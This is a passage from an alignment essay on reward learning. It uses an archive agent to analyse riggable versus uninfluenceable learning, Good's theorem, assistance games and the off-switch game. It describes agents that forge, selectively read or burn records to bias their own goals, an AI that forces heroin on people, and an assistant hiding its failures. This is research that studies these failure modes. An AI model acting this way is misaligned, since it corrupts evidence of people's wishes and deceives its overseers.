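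The examples fit this reading if we treat each possible world as a patient. When the parents disagree, asking the father instead of the mother changes the child's goal from banker to doctor in one world and from doctor to banker in another, so the average change is zero. In the chess example, inverting changes the goal in both worlds. However, the effect that matters is on which reward function is correct, not on the agent's beliefs about it. There is nothing wrong with opening a letter in the archive, even though it changes those beliefs in every world.

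### The partial converse and its price

*Learning and manipulating learning* describes unriggability as a syntactic condition on the algebra of the probabilities, and uninfluenceability as a semantic condition on what the agent is learning about. It also says the two are almost equivalent, which is surprising given the chess example. The explanation is in what the theorem allows a modeller to change.

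Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable process with the same average goal after every complete history. An agent would therefore value every policy the same, and behave the same, under either process. But the second process may use a different set of environments and a different prior over them. The new prior only has to give the same probability to each next observation, given the history and the agent's action, so it may change the what-if probabilities.

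The chess player has an equivalent of this kind. Suppose that its goal is fixed from the start, and that the coin always lands so that the agent ends up with that goal. If the goal is for white to win, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves its goal alone and tails if the agent inverts it. If the goal is for white not to win, the coin does the reverse. Each face still comes up half the time after either choice. The agent is learning a fact that it cannot change, but only because the modeller has invented a coin whose result depends on the agent's choice.

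The child's four worlds can stay as they are if the modeller is willing to invent strange goals. Armstrong and colleagues give this value map:

| World | Reward function |
| --- | --- |
| Both would say "banker" | 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor |
| The parents would disagree | 1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor |
| Both would say "doctor" | 3/2 × doctor − 1/2 × banker |

If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it is equally likely that both parents would say "banker" and that they would disagree. The average of the first two reward functions is the banker goal, as it should be. But when both parents recommend banking, the map gives a reward function that penalizes success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. Doubling the reward function when the parents agree and giving no reward when they disagree would work equally well, so the map isn't unique.

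The equivalence requires more impossible environments if the child learns more. In another version, the parents write down their answers, the child chooses which one to follow, and then both answers are revealed, so the child knows exactly which of the four worlds it is in. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father wrote "doctor", then in that same world the value map would have to give the banker goal to a child that chose its mother and the doctor goal to a child that chose its father. No mixture of reward functions can do this. Armstrong and colleagues restore the equivalence by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written.

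If a designer chose a target in the past so that the agent could not change it, the designer should not accept that repair. The repaired equivalence holds only if the agent can change the past, so it gives no assurance that the agent's learning process treats the past as fixed.

### A ghost and a diary

The child's four-worlds process is unriggable only because the child thinks its mother favouring banking and its father medicine is exactly as likely as the reverse. Armstrong points out that this equality is an unstable coincidence. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary before asking either parent, and the diary makes it 80% likely that she will say "banker". The chance of the banker goal is now 80% if the child asks its mother but still 50% if it asks its father, so learning something true has let the child influence its goal by choosing whom to ask.

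If the child might have found the diary, the process was riggable from the beginning. It counted as unriggable only because the model left out that possibility.

Armstrong compares this with a story in which a ghost has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. There are now only two possible worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might hold. The child still has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so asking would not reveal which of the two stories it is in. But the process is now uninfluenceable, and it stays that way even if the ghost's diary turns up. The diary might make "banker" 80% likely, but it would do so whichever parent the child asked.

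The ghost is an odd way to get the same answer from two parents, who could also have talked it over beforehand. The process is stable because both answers depend on a single fact. *Uninfluenceable agents* therefore suggests thinking of "uninfluenceable" as "unriggable given any background information about the universe".

In an archive, the fact the agent cannot change can be what the past people valued. Suppose there are two boxes of letters, and the agent's goal is whatever the first letter it opens names. If both boxes are equally likely to yield a letter naming goal E, the process is unriggable, but once the agent finds a catalogue that describes the boxes, it can pick its goal by picking a box. If the goal is instead what the people wanted, the catalogue may change the probability that the goal is E, but after that the agent's choice of box cannot change that probability on average.

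### A fixed fact may be the wrong fact

A process is uninfluenceable if some value map reproduces it, whether or not that map is sensible. *Reward function learning the learning process* warns that a process that never learns and gives the same probabilities after every history is uninfluenceable. So is a process that learns what the adult wants and does the opposite. The process would still be uninfluenceable if the robot took its instructions from the infant, as long as the infant's answer was always the one that counted.

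The letter in the archive corresponds to the infant. An agent could have the goal of serving whatever the letter named when the agent first started. The agent cannot change that fact, just as it cannot change which words were placed in the envelope an hour ago. A learning process that tracks the fact correctly is therefore uninfluenceable, even though the fact is only about a piece of paper.

If the letter is 90% accurate, the mistake does not change what the agent does, because under either value map it pursues the goal named in the letter. If the letter is only 60% accurate, an agent that serves the people pursues E whichever letter it reads, which is worth 5 to them. An agent that serves the letter still pursues H after an H letter, so its plan is worth only (0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 4) / 2 = 4.2 to the people. Both agents have learned their target properly, and neither would gain by forging the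 letter.

An agent that learns a fact about the right people can also go wrong by misreading them. In the discussion of heroin, Armstrong answered Taylor by imagining an AI that can predict what people will do and assumes they are perfectly rational. It foresees that a person forced to take heroin will ask for more. It can conclude that the person has always liked heroin on condition that somebody forces it on them. Since that preference would have existed from the start, an uninfluenceable process could learn it, and the AI would still have a reason to force the drug on them.

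Designers would normally hope to catch such mistakes by watching the agent and correcting it, but Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" refer to. *Reward function learning the learning process* suggests that designers might reasonably accept a little rigging in return for other advantages. If they insist on an uninfluenceable process and mistakenly choose the letter, their later protests will not correct the agent, because they cannot change what the letter named.

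## Forging records

So far, the agent with the archive could only open the letter or leave it shut. Suppose it can also throw the letter away unread and replace it in the drawer with a forged one that names goal E. Forging the letter lowers the agent's reward by 1, whichever goal the people really had. The agent then reads the letter in the drawer and acts on its posterior.

### What the forgery is worth

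Under the naive rule, an E letter makes E 90% likely, so pursuing E looks worth 9. The agent forges the letter because this leaves 8 after the penalty of 1 for forging, compared with 6.3 for reading honestly.

The people do worse because the agent threw away the only evidence of their real goal without looking at it. That goal is still equally likely to be E or H, so pursuing E is worth 5 to them, or 4 after the cost. They would have done better if the agent had never touched the archive.

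| Action | Value under the naive rule | Value under full Bayesian updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the letter | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Leave it shut | 5 | 5 |
| Forge an E letter | 8 | 4 |
| Forge an H letter | 2.6 | 4 |

An agent that uses full Bayesian updating would learn nothing from a letter it wrote itself, so forging the letter would leave the probability of E at 0.5.

The naive rule breaks conservation of expected evidence. If the agent reads honestly, the average posterior for E stays at the prior of 0.5. If it forges an E letter, the posterior is always 0.9, so the average rises to 0.9. Forging an H letter lowers the average to 0.1. The agent can choose among these averages, which makes the naive rule riggable.

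Whether the naive agent rigs the process depends on how much each goal is worth. If pursuing H were also worth 10, honest reading would be worth 9 and forging 8, so the agent would not forge the letter. In the original example, it would accept a loss of up to 2.7 to forge it.

An agent that does full Bayesian updating has no motive to fool itself with forged records. But a forgery might still persuade people who read the archive, and planted copies of the past people might change whom the agent's instructions refer to.

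### A planner that knows more than the learner

The naive agent gets its figure of 8 from two inconsistent beliefs. It plans on the letter in the drawer naming E, because it will write the letter itself, but it then learns from the letter as if it were written by one of the past people, who might just as well have named H. Forging is worthwhile only while the agent's learning leaves out information that its planning uses.

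Jessica Taylor wrote down an agent of this kind in the comments on Armstrong's 2016 post about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a guess at what he had in mind. Her agent has two models. P predicts what evidence will follow each action. Q contains the prior over goals and an account of how each goal would show up in the evidence. In the terms of the archive, the agent scores an action like this:

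score(action) = Σ P(evidence | action) × [value of the best plan, judged by Q after that evidence] − cost

For the forgery, P assigns a probability of 1 to an E letter, and Q assigns a value of 9 to the best plan after an E letter. The score is 1 × 9 − 1 = 8.

Taylor thought this model looked very odd, and she knew of nobody who had recommended it for learning human values. Armstrong replied that it wasn't what he meant. Paul Christiano asked why anyone would give an agent two models. He argued that if Q predicts badly, the agent will do badly anyway, and adding a better predictor does not look like a promising fix.

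Designers can create this arrangement unintentionally by training an agent with a hand-written update rule. Armstrong and colleagues created it deliberately in a small simulation of the child who asks for career advice. The agent moves around a grid of twelve squares, with money one step to the north and the mother two steps to the east. Each step lowers the score by 0.1. The mother always says "banker", so the agent could go straight to the money and score 9.9. But the update rule makes the banker goal certain only after the agent has asked a parent. Over many rounds of trial and error, the agent learned to walk to the mother, hear the answer and come back for the money, scoring 9.5. Training had in effect taught the agent what she would say, but the update rule could not use that knowledge.

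That agent wasted only 0.4. The same gap between planning and learning could make an agent waste much more if it had a different update rule or could forge records.

### Shah and Armstrong on the estimator

Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong argued about this gap in May 2020. Armstrong's *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* had criticised a common answer to worries about value learning, which is to give the AI a prior over human preferences and let it update. He thought almost all the difficulty was in the updating. An AI can't learn anything about what people want from what they do without an assumption that connects the two, which he called a bridging law. One bridging law is that people know their own reward function and pursue it with some random mistakes. Armstrong warned that an AI that relied on this law could find that its best policy was to drug people with heroin.

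Shah replied that this depends on what one means by the best policy, and described two designs. The first has an estimator and an actor. The estimator assigns probabilities to reward functions and updates them on the assumption that people usually choose what is better for them. At the end, it scores the whole course of events using its final probabilities. The actor has an accurate model of the world and tries to maximize that score. Shah agreed that this actor would rig the estimator, for example by getting people addicted to heroin so that the estimator would conclude they loved it. He was puzzled about why anyone would pair a smart actor with a dumb estimator and give them different objectives.

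His second design uses an assistance game, the later name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the designers specify such a game with the same mistake about how people behave, find the best policy for the game as written, and deploy it in the real world. The AI might give somebody heroin to find out whether they like it. When they ask for more, it might wrongly conclude that it should keep supplying them. This could be just as harmful, but the AI would not have given them the heroin to make them ask for more.

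Armstrong answered that a single system was enough to cause the problem, with "no conflict between estimator and actor". His 2016 reply to Taylor described an AI that foresaw the requests for more heroin and treated them as rational. Such an AI would not regard any of this as rigging.

Shah then put his claim in terms of conservation of expected evidence. An assistance game is defined to have a fixed true reward function. The best policy must treat it as a Bayesian would, so no action can move its expected probability in a chosen direction. An actor, which he now called the controller, can trick an estimator only if the estimator is badly calibrated or the controller knows something the estimator does not. Shah's remedy was to train the AI to maximise expected reward under the prior, which closes the gap between controller and estimator, "at least at optimality".

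The archive example shows why this works. A plan's score under the prior is its average result across the four environments, judged in each by what the people there wanted. Forging a letter and pursuing E scores 9 where they wanted E and −1 where they wanted H, for an average of 4. Reading the letter and doing what it says scores 10 when an E letter is right, 4 when an H letter is right and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 4 = 6.3. The agent's posterior is not part of the scoring, so a forgery that improves the posterior gains nothing.

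An assistant that plays an assistance game well may even repair a source of evidence. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software on a machine where error logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing for 0. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing. If the assistant switches the log back on, the user runs the experiment only when the software works, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore lets the user see its failures, while one trained to win the user's approval might hide them.

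Shah's guarantee covers only optimal play, so an agent that only approximates the best policy may still have a learner that its planner can fool. Optimal play is hard to reach. Emmons and colleagues point out that finding the best pair of policies is computationally intractable in general, and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gave what it describes as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly.

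Some of the objections Armstrong sets out in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* concern how much context an update needs. If somebody keeps going back to a restaurant for the Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to friends, they probably like it. But if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks the hot pot himself, their visits are little evidence of that. An archive raises the same difficulty, since a letter of praise to a landlord may not be evidence of affection.

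He also argued that behaviour that looks like rigging can be a legitimate way to serve a fixed reward function. Suppose an operation would help a patient, but the patient values it only if they consent. An AI that served this patient would try to persuade them to consent, so it would be seeking a particular answer, much like the AI in the cake-or-death story.

Shah accepted most of this and narrowed his claim. He argued only that an optimal policy would not rig its learning relative to the prior of the game it was built for, not that writing down an assistance game automatically makes an AI safe. Armstrong, who added a note to his post saying that he had misunderstood Shah, agreed that no rigging can happen if the prior and the updates concern things the AI can't influence. But he warned that many schemes only appear to meet this condition. For example, an AI that starts at 50-50 between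 cake and death and then updates on whatever its programmer says seems to have a prior and an update, but its learning is entirely riggable.

Armstrong's warning applies to archives. "Start at 50-50 between E and H, then give 90% to the goal that the letter names" is the naive rule, even though it also sounds like a prior and an update. A designer can find this out by checking what the rule does with a letter that the agent wrote itself.

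### An agent that forgets

Full Bayesian updating protects the archive partly because the agent remembers what it did. Suppose the agent can swap the letter on Monday but will have forgotten the swap by Tuesday, when it opens the drawer, believes the letter and acts on it. When the agent plans on Monday, it knows about the swap, but when it learns from the letter on Tuesday, it doesn't, so there is again a gap between planner and learner.

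Monday's agent has a motive to forge the letter only if it scores its plan by what it will believe on Tuesday, which makes the forgery worth 8. If it instead uses its Monday beliefs about the people's real goal, the forgery is worth 4, because Tuesday's agent would pursue E, which has only an even chance of being that goal. Leaving the original letter in the drawer is worth 6.3, so an agent that cares about the real goal would not want to mislead itself, even if the forgery would go undetected.

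Armstrong and colleagues' value formula uses the agent's final goals. This is normally harmless in an uninfluenceable process, because a complete history includes everything the agent has done. But if the process uses only what the agent remembers on Tuesday, it gives the same answer whether or not the agent forged the letter. The process is then riggable, and an agent that maximised this value would forge the letter.

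Tuesday's agent can partly protect itself if it knows that it might have forged. Emmons and colleagues show that a player can form calibrated beliefs, whose probabilities match how often they are true, even when its partner interferes with the evidence. To do this, the player must know its partner's policy, or at least have calibrated probabilities for what that policy might be. Tuesday's agent can be the player and Monday's agent its partner. Suppose Tuesday's agent thinks there was an even chance that it forged an E letter. An E letter then had a probability of 0.95 if the people wanted E and 0.55 if they wanted H, so the posterior for E is 0.95 / 1.5, or about 63%.

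This is right on average over the occasions when the agent forged and those when it didn't, but 63% is still too high for the occasions when it forged. If Monday's agent scored its plan by Tuesday's beliefs, forging would still score slightly higher than not forging, at 5.33 against 4.97.

### A successor that inherits the archive

The agent may instead hand the archive over to a newer system. If both systems serve the same past people and the old one pursues their real goal, it has no reason to forge because, as before, the forgery is worth 4 and an intact letter is worth 6.3. The old system does have a reason to forge if the designers reward it according to the new one's estimate of how well it has done.

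Suppose the old system used the naive rule and forged an E letter before it retired. If the new system treats the letter as genuine, it expects 9 from pursuing E, and the people get 5 on average. Given an accurate account of how its predecessor worked, it can deduce that the letter is a forgery and put E back at 50%, but it still pursues E and the people still get 5. The original letter would have raised their average to 6.3, but the new system can't recover that letter from anything it infers about its predecessor.

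Knowing about the forgery helps if other evidence is available. Suppose a second letter turns up, also 90% accurate. A system that trusts the forgery starts with a 90% probability for E. An H letter would only lower that to 50%, at which pursuing E is still the better choice, so the system expects to gain nothing by reading the second letter. A system that has recognised the forgery starts at 50%, and reading the letter is worth up to 1.3 to it.

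An old system might forge a record for the people's benefit in one situation. Suppose it once spoke to a friend of the letter writer, now dead, and is 99% sure that the people wanted H. The letter names E, and the old system cannot leave its successor a note. If it does nothing, the successor will pursue E, which is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If it replaces the letter with one that names H, the successor will pursue H, which is worth 0.99 × 4 − 1 = 2.96.

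Emmons and colleagues prove that cases like this exist. In their example, an assistant knows which versions of a program will work on the user's machine but cannot tell the user, so its best policy is to hide the other versions from the list. They also prove that the assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information, or if it can send the user messages freely. Designers can therefore easily remove this motive by letting the old system leave a note.

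### An agent that thinks forgery is impossible

Finally, designers might give the agent a prior that wrongly treats records as unforgeable. The agent then expects the letter in the drawer to name the people's real goal with 90% accuracy, no matter what the agent does. It takes every letter at face value, as the naive agent does.

However, this agent does not forge. It holds the same mistaken belief when it plans, so it expects that even after it has written "E" on a fresh sheet, the letter will name H half the time. It therefore expects 5.3 from forging, which is the 6.3 it expects from reading minus the penalty of 1. Christiano had argued more generally, in his discussion with Armstrong, that an AI that fails to recognise its influence on the evidence won't try to use that influence. He could not construct any Bayesian agent, however wrong its model, that would manipulate evidence in this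 way.

Forgeries can still mislead the agent. If somebody else plants an E letter, the agent will believe it and see no need to check it against other evidence. The agent might also forge evidence by accident. If it restored a faded letter and guessed at a missing word, it could later mistake its guess for part of the original. It would also see no point in paying for a lock on the drawer. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a similar concern that priors ruling out influence where it is clearly possible involve strange assumptions about the world, which might make the agent unsafe or very inefficient.

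The mistake also seems unlikely to last. An agent that expects its own handwriting to come out wrong half the time makes bad predictions, and anyone who wanted a more capable agent would try to correct them. Taylor asked Armstrong whether he was worried that an AI whose model of people predicted badly would eventually replace that model. If the agent uses the better model everywhere, it becomes a full Bayesian and still has no motive to forge. But if it uses the better model only for planning and still takes letters at face value, forging is worth 8 again.

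## Selecting and destroying records

An agent can also steer the naive rule without forging anything, by choosing which genuine records to read. Suppose the archive holds an official gazette as well as the letter, and the agent has time to read only one. The gazette's editors followed an official line, so an issue names goal E 80% of the time, whatever the people wanted. The agent knows this and uses it when planning, but it learns by the naive rule, which treats the gazette as 90% accurate, like the letter.

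Under this rule, the agent expects 9 after reading an issue that names E and 3.6 after one that names H. The gazette is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 7.92, compared with 6.3 for the letter, so the agent reads the gazette. It then pursues E 80% of the time and H 20% of the time, regardless of what the people wanted. Pursuing E blindly is worth 5 to them and pursuing H blindly is worth 2, so they get 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, less than the 5 they would have got if the agent had read nothing and pursued E.

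| Action | Value under the naive rule | Value under full Bayesian updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the letter | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Read the gazette | 7.92 | 5 |
| Read nothing | 5 | 5 |

Full Bayesian updating gives the gazette no weight. The gazette had a 0.8 probability of naming E whether the people wanted E or H, so an issue that names E leaves the probability that they wanted E at 50%. The agent would pursue E whatever the gazette named, so it reads the letter instead.

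If a source names E with probability g, whatever the truth, the naive rule assigns it a value of 3.6 + 5.4g. This exceeds 6.3 whenever g is above 1/2, so the naive agent would prefer any source that leaned even slightly towards E. An auditor looking for forgeries would find nothing wrong, because the gazette is genuine.

A source can lean towards E and still be informative. Suppose the gazette always named E when the people wanted E, and also did so 60% of the time when they wanted H. It would still name E 80% of the time overall, so the naive rule would still value it at 7.92. But an issue that named H would now prove that the people wanted H. An agent that used full Bayesian updating would pursue H in that case and E otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.8.

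### Stopping at a welcome letter

An agent can also select evidence by reading until the results look good and then stopping, which statisticians call optional stopping. Suppose the archive contains unlimited letters, each independently 90% accurate, and the agent wants to end up believing in E because E is easier.

An agent that uses full Bayesian updating could read until the E letters outnumber the H letters by one. Each E letter multiplies the odds of E by nine and each H letter divides them by nine, so the probability of E is 0.9 when the agent stops, however many letters it has read.

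If the people wanted E, the search always succeeds in the end. If they wanted H, it succeeds with some probability x. The first letter names E by mistake 10% of the time, which ends the search. Otherwise the agent is one letter further behind and has to gain a lead of one letter twice, so x = 0.1 + 0.9x². The relevant solution is x = 1/9. The overall probability of success is therefore (1 + 1/9) / 2 = 5/9. When the search fails, H letters increasingly outnumber E letters and the probability of E falls towards 0. The agent's final probability of E is on average 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0 = 0.5, the same as at the start.

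The same holds for any other stopping rule. A stopping rule is part of a policy, and Armstrong and colleagues prove that the martingale property of unriggable processes holds for every policy. The average also limits how often the agent can get the answer it wants. The agent cannot reach 0.9 more than 5/9 of the time, because then the average would exceed 0.5.

The agent doesn't need to correct for having chosen when to stop, as long as it counts every letter it has read and nothing else influenced its decision. Given those letters, it would have stopped at the same point whichever goal the people had, so the decision to stop provides no further information about that goal.

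A naive agent can do much better by its own estimate. Suppose it reads until a letter names E, takes that letter at face value, and ignores the ones it put aside. One letter in ten is wrong, so an E letter will turn up eventually even if the people wanted H. The agent always ends up with a probability of 90% for E, as it would by forging the letter, but without the penalty for forging. It values its plan at 9, but the people get 5. An agent that used full Bayesian updating, saw only the final letter, and knew how the search worked would leave E at 50%, because the search was bound to produce an E letter.

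The AI also gains by stopping if the learning process updates in one large jump. In the cake-or-death story, for example, the AI stopped its enquiries just before they would have committed it to cake. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, a process that mixes Bayesian updating with function approximation, which replaces the exact calculation with a fitted formula, may also be exploitable.

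A lopsided search is not always a sign of bias. Suppose the archive holds only two letters, and reading the second lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. If the first letter names E, the second is useless, because pursuing E will be best whatever it names. If the first letter names H, reading the second is worth 0.54, because it might name E and change the agent's plan. An honest agent therefore stops after an E letter and keeps reading after an H letter, even though this makes it look as if it is trying to find E.

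### Burning an unwelcome letter

Now suppose there is only one letter again, and the designers require the agent to read whatever is in the drawer before it acts. A clerk whom the agent trusts completely has seen the letter and mentions that it names H.

The naive rule does not use the clerk's remark, because it updates only when the agent reads a record. The agent expects 3.6 if it reads the letter. If it burns the letter unread, it stays at 50-50 and expects 5 from pursuing E, so it burns the letter and would accept a loss of up to 1.4 to do so. The agent is again planning with information that its learning leaves out, which is also why an agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues avoided asking its parents. The probability that the people wanted E is only 0.1, so the agent's plan is worth 1 to them instead of 3.6.

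Under full Bayesian updating, the clerk's remark has already raised the probability of H to 0.9. The agent will pursue H and expect 3.6 whether it reads the letter or burns it, so burning the letter gains the agent nothing.

The naive agent has a reason to consult the clerk before opening the drawer. It reads the letter if the clerk reports an E letter, expecting 9, and burns it if the clerk reports an H letter, expecting 5. The average is 7, compared with 6.3 for reading the letter without asking. But the agent now pursues E in every case, so the people get 5, the same as they would without the archive.

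The two learning processes differ even more if the clerk is unreliable. Suppose he is right about the letter 80% of the time, and he reports that it names H. The naive agent expects 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.68 from reading, so it still prefers to burn the letter. An agent that does full Bayesian updating raises its probability that the people wanted H to 0.74. Without the letter, it would pursue H and expect 0.74 × 4 = 2.96. With the letter it expects 4.68, so it would give up as much as 1.72 in expected value to read it, which is more than before the clerk's report.

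Destruction can also leave evidence. If a successor finds ashes in the drawer and knows that the old agent burned only H letters, it can conclude that the people probably wanted H. The old agent would have to burn some E letters too to hide this.

### Good's theorem

Full Bayesian updating gives the agent no reason to avoid the letter. This follows from a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, which states that if an agent updates correctly and maximises expected value, free information never lowers the value it can expect.

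*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer to act on a probability that takes account of more evidence, if a probability based on less evidence can be just as correct relative to that evidence. Good answered that an agent should expect to do at least as well by looking at the further evidence before acting. He also treated the evidence an agent already has as a kind of record, so that consulting the record is an observation. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

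The archive shows how the proof works. Each entry in this table is the probability of seeing that letter multiplied by the value of the plan after seeing it:

| Plan | Letter names E | Letter names H | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursue E | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Pursue H | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Best plan for each letter | 4.5 | 1.8 | 6.3 |

An agent that hasn't read the letter has to choose one row and accept both of its entries. An agent that reads the letter can choose the best entry in each column. The sum of the best entries can't be less than the sum of any single row, because each best entry is at least as large as the corresponding entry in that row. In general:

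Σ max [P(record) × value(plan | record)] ≥ max Σ [P(record) × value(plan | record)]

The sums run over the possible records, and each maximum is over plans. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants to maximise total income will do at least as well by choosing the best tax scheme for each state separately as by choosing the best single scheme for the whole country.

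The gain is positive unless some plan is best whatever the record turns out to be. Reading the original gazette gains nothing because pursuing E is the best response to every issue.

The gain from the letter, or its value of information, is 6.3 − 5 = 1.3. For a letter that is right with probability a, the value is 7a − 5, as long as the letter is accurate enough to affect what the agent does.

An agent whose learning process is uninfluenceable, and whose value map picks out what the people wanted, would therefore give up as much as 1.3 to save the unread letter from certain destruction. If there were a 20% chance that a fire would destroy the letter before the agent read it, the agent would give up as much as 0.26 for a fireproof box. But once the agent has read the letter and will remember it, the paper is worth nothing to it as evidence, and the agent might prefer to use the paper for something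 else.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem for any random variable and suggests reading it to mean that a Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself. If a successor shares the agent's goals and prior and has read the letter, the agent can let it decide and expect 6.3.

A similar argument supports a well-known proposal for keeping machines under control. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that a robot will want to keep its off switch if it is uncertain how good an outcome would be and treats a person's use of the switch as information about that. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with Rob, an assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice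 will refuse whenever the value is negative, which raises the average to 18. Rob should therefore be willing to give up to 8 to keep the option of asking her, just as the agent in the archive should be willing to give up 1.3 to keep the letter.

### Conditions and exceptions

Good's theorem needs several conditions. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, and London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, set them out in slightly different ways:

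- The agent maximises expected value using precise probabilities.
- It is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the plan that is best by its new probabilities.
- Looking costs nothing and doesn't change the available plans or how the agent scores their results.
- The agent's actions don't affect the facts it is learning about.
- Looking tells the agent exactly which of several mutually exclusive answers is true.

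The naive agent does not update by Bayes' rule, so its wish to burn the letter doesn't contradict the theorem. Ahmed and Salow cite a 1989 paper in which Geanakoplos traces failures of the theorem to mistakes in processing information, including forgetting and taking a signal at face value.

A target in the past helps with two of the conditions. Neth points out that when Rob asks Alice about the hotel, his question might change what she wants. Nothing the agent does, including reading a dead person's letter, can change what that person wanted. London and Mohseni credit Seidenfeld with showing in 2009 that the theorem can fail merely because actions and facts are not independent. The agent that sets a coin to choose its own goal lacks this independence.

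Good's theorem also assumes that the agent's values are settled. London and Mohseni prove a companion result for an agent that is still working out its values. In their model, the agent does better on average by pausing to refine them, provided that its current valuation of each option equals the valuation it expects to have afterwards. This condition is close to conservation of expected evidence. An agent would violate it if it could count on finding, after reflection, that goal E means something easier.

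Fixing the target in the past does not stop other people from reacting when an agent acquires information. London and Mohseni cite Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that such reactions can leave that agent worse off. If a supplier saw the agent open the letter, for example, he might guess that the agent was about to commit to a plan and raise his prices. If the increase exceeded 1.3 whichever plan the agent chose, reading the letter would be a mistake.

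The theorem also concerns an agent's own decisions. Neth notes that the argument doesn't work when one agent decides whether another should have more information, a point Good made in 1974. An old system that can't pass on its private evidence may therefore have a well-meant reason to burn a letter, as well as to forge one. Suppose the old system has read a letter that names H but is still 99% sure that the people wanted E. If its successor reads the letter, the successor will pursue H, which has an expected value of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 by the old system's estimate. If the old system burns the letter, the successor will pursue E, which has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9.

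An agent may also avoid information if it isn't free to decide how much weight to give it. In another of Neth's examples, the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking her is worth 40, and asking her and doing whatever she says is worth 40.5. Neth observes that this advantage can disappear if Rob might mishear her. If a bad line swapped "yes" and "no" only 2% of the time, obeying what he heard would be worth about 39.7, so Rob would do better not to ask. The same problem arises in the archive if the letter is only 60% accurate and the designers have told the agent to follow any letter it reads. As before, following the letter is worth 4.2 to the people, less than the 5 they get if the agent pursues E without it, so an agent that cared only about the people would burn the letter to avoid having to obey it.

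Neth's main objection is that an agent can rarely be certain that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction. He argues that if the agent assigns any nonzero probability to updating incorrectly, it will face some decision in which it should refuse free information.

How much this matters in the archive depends on the size of the doubt. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to reading "E" as "H" and "H" as "E" without noticing. Reading correctly is worth 6.3 and reading in reverse is worth 0.7, so reading is worth 6.3 − 5.6q, which stays above 5 until q reaches about 23%. With a 1% chance of failure, the letter is still worth 1.24. I think the objection is right as a criticism of the guarantee, but a small doubt only slightly lowers the value of a record that was worth a lot, and matters more for records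 that were hardly worth reading.

Other exceptions involve agents that don't maximise expected value with precise probabilities. Neth discusses decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes and can therefore recommend avoiding evidence that might mislead. These theories wouldn't lead the agent to avoid this letter, because reading it reduces the chance of pursuing the wrong goal from 50% to 10%. The exception matters more when the agent has a safe option that it would give up after reading. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing decision theories for them. This could easily apply to an archive, since designers may struggle to justify an exact prior for what people wanted decades ago.

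Ahmed and Salow offer a stranger counterexample, in which the agent updates correctly but cannot tell exactly what it has seen. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows these to the true direction and the two next to it. You can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd and another that pays a dollar if it is even, for 60 cents each. If the hand is at 52, a glance leaves 51, 52 and 53. Two of these are odd, so you buy the odd bet and lose. You lose in the same way at every position, so you would do better not to look.

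You could avoid this problem if you knew that your evidence was "51 to 53", since only a hand at 52 gives that evidence. Ahmed and Salow argue that you might have the evidence without knowing that you have it, though they accept that philosophers disagree about this. Blurred evidence alone is not enough to cause the problem. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to agents that update on uncertain information, so faded handwriting need not make a letter harmful to read. An agent that can inspect a log of its own inputs also seems less likely than someone glancing at the clock to be unsure what its evidence is.

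Ahmed and Salow propose that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, even if it never learns the answer. Their counterexamples do not refute this principle. In the archive, an agent that doubted its own reading could set up a simple machine to check which goal the letter named and start the corresponding plan. If the machine were reliable, the arrangement would be worth 6.3, and the agent would need the letter to survive until the machine had read it.

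## How language models learn from fabricated and selected documents

The naive rule and full Bayesian updating are idealised. A designer with a real archive today would probably give it to a large language model, a program that learns to predict text. The designer could put the letters in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, or train the model further on them, which changes the model itself. Researchers have studied both kinds of learning, mostly with ordinary facts rather than past people's values.

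### Sources in the prompt

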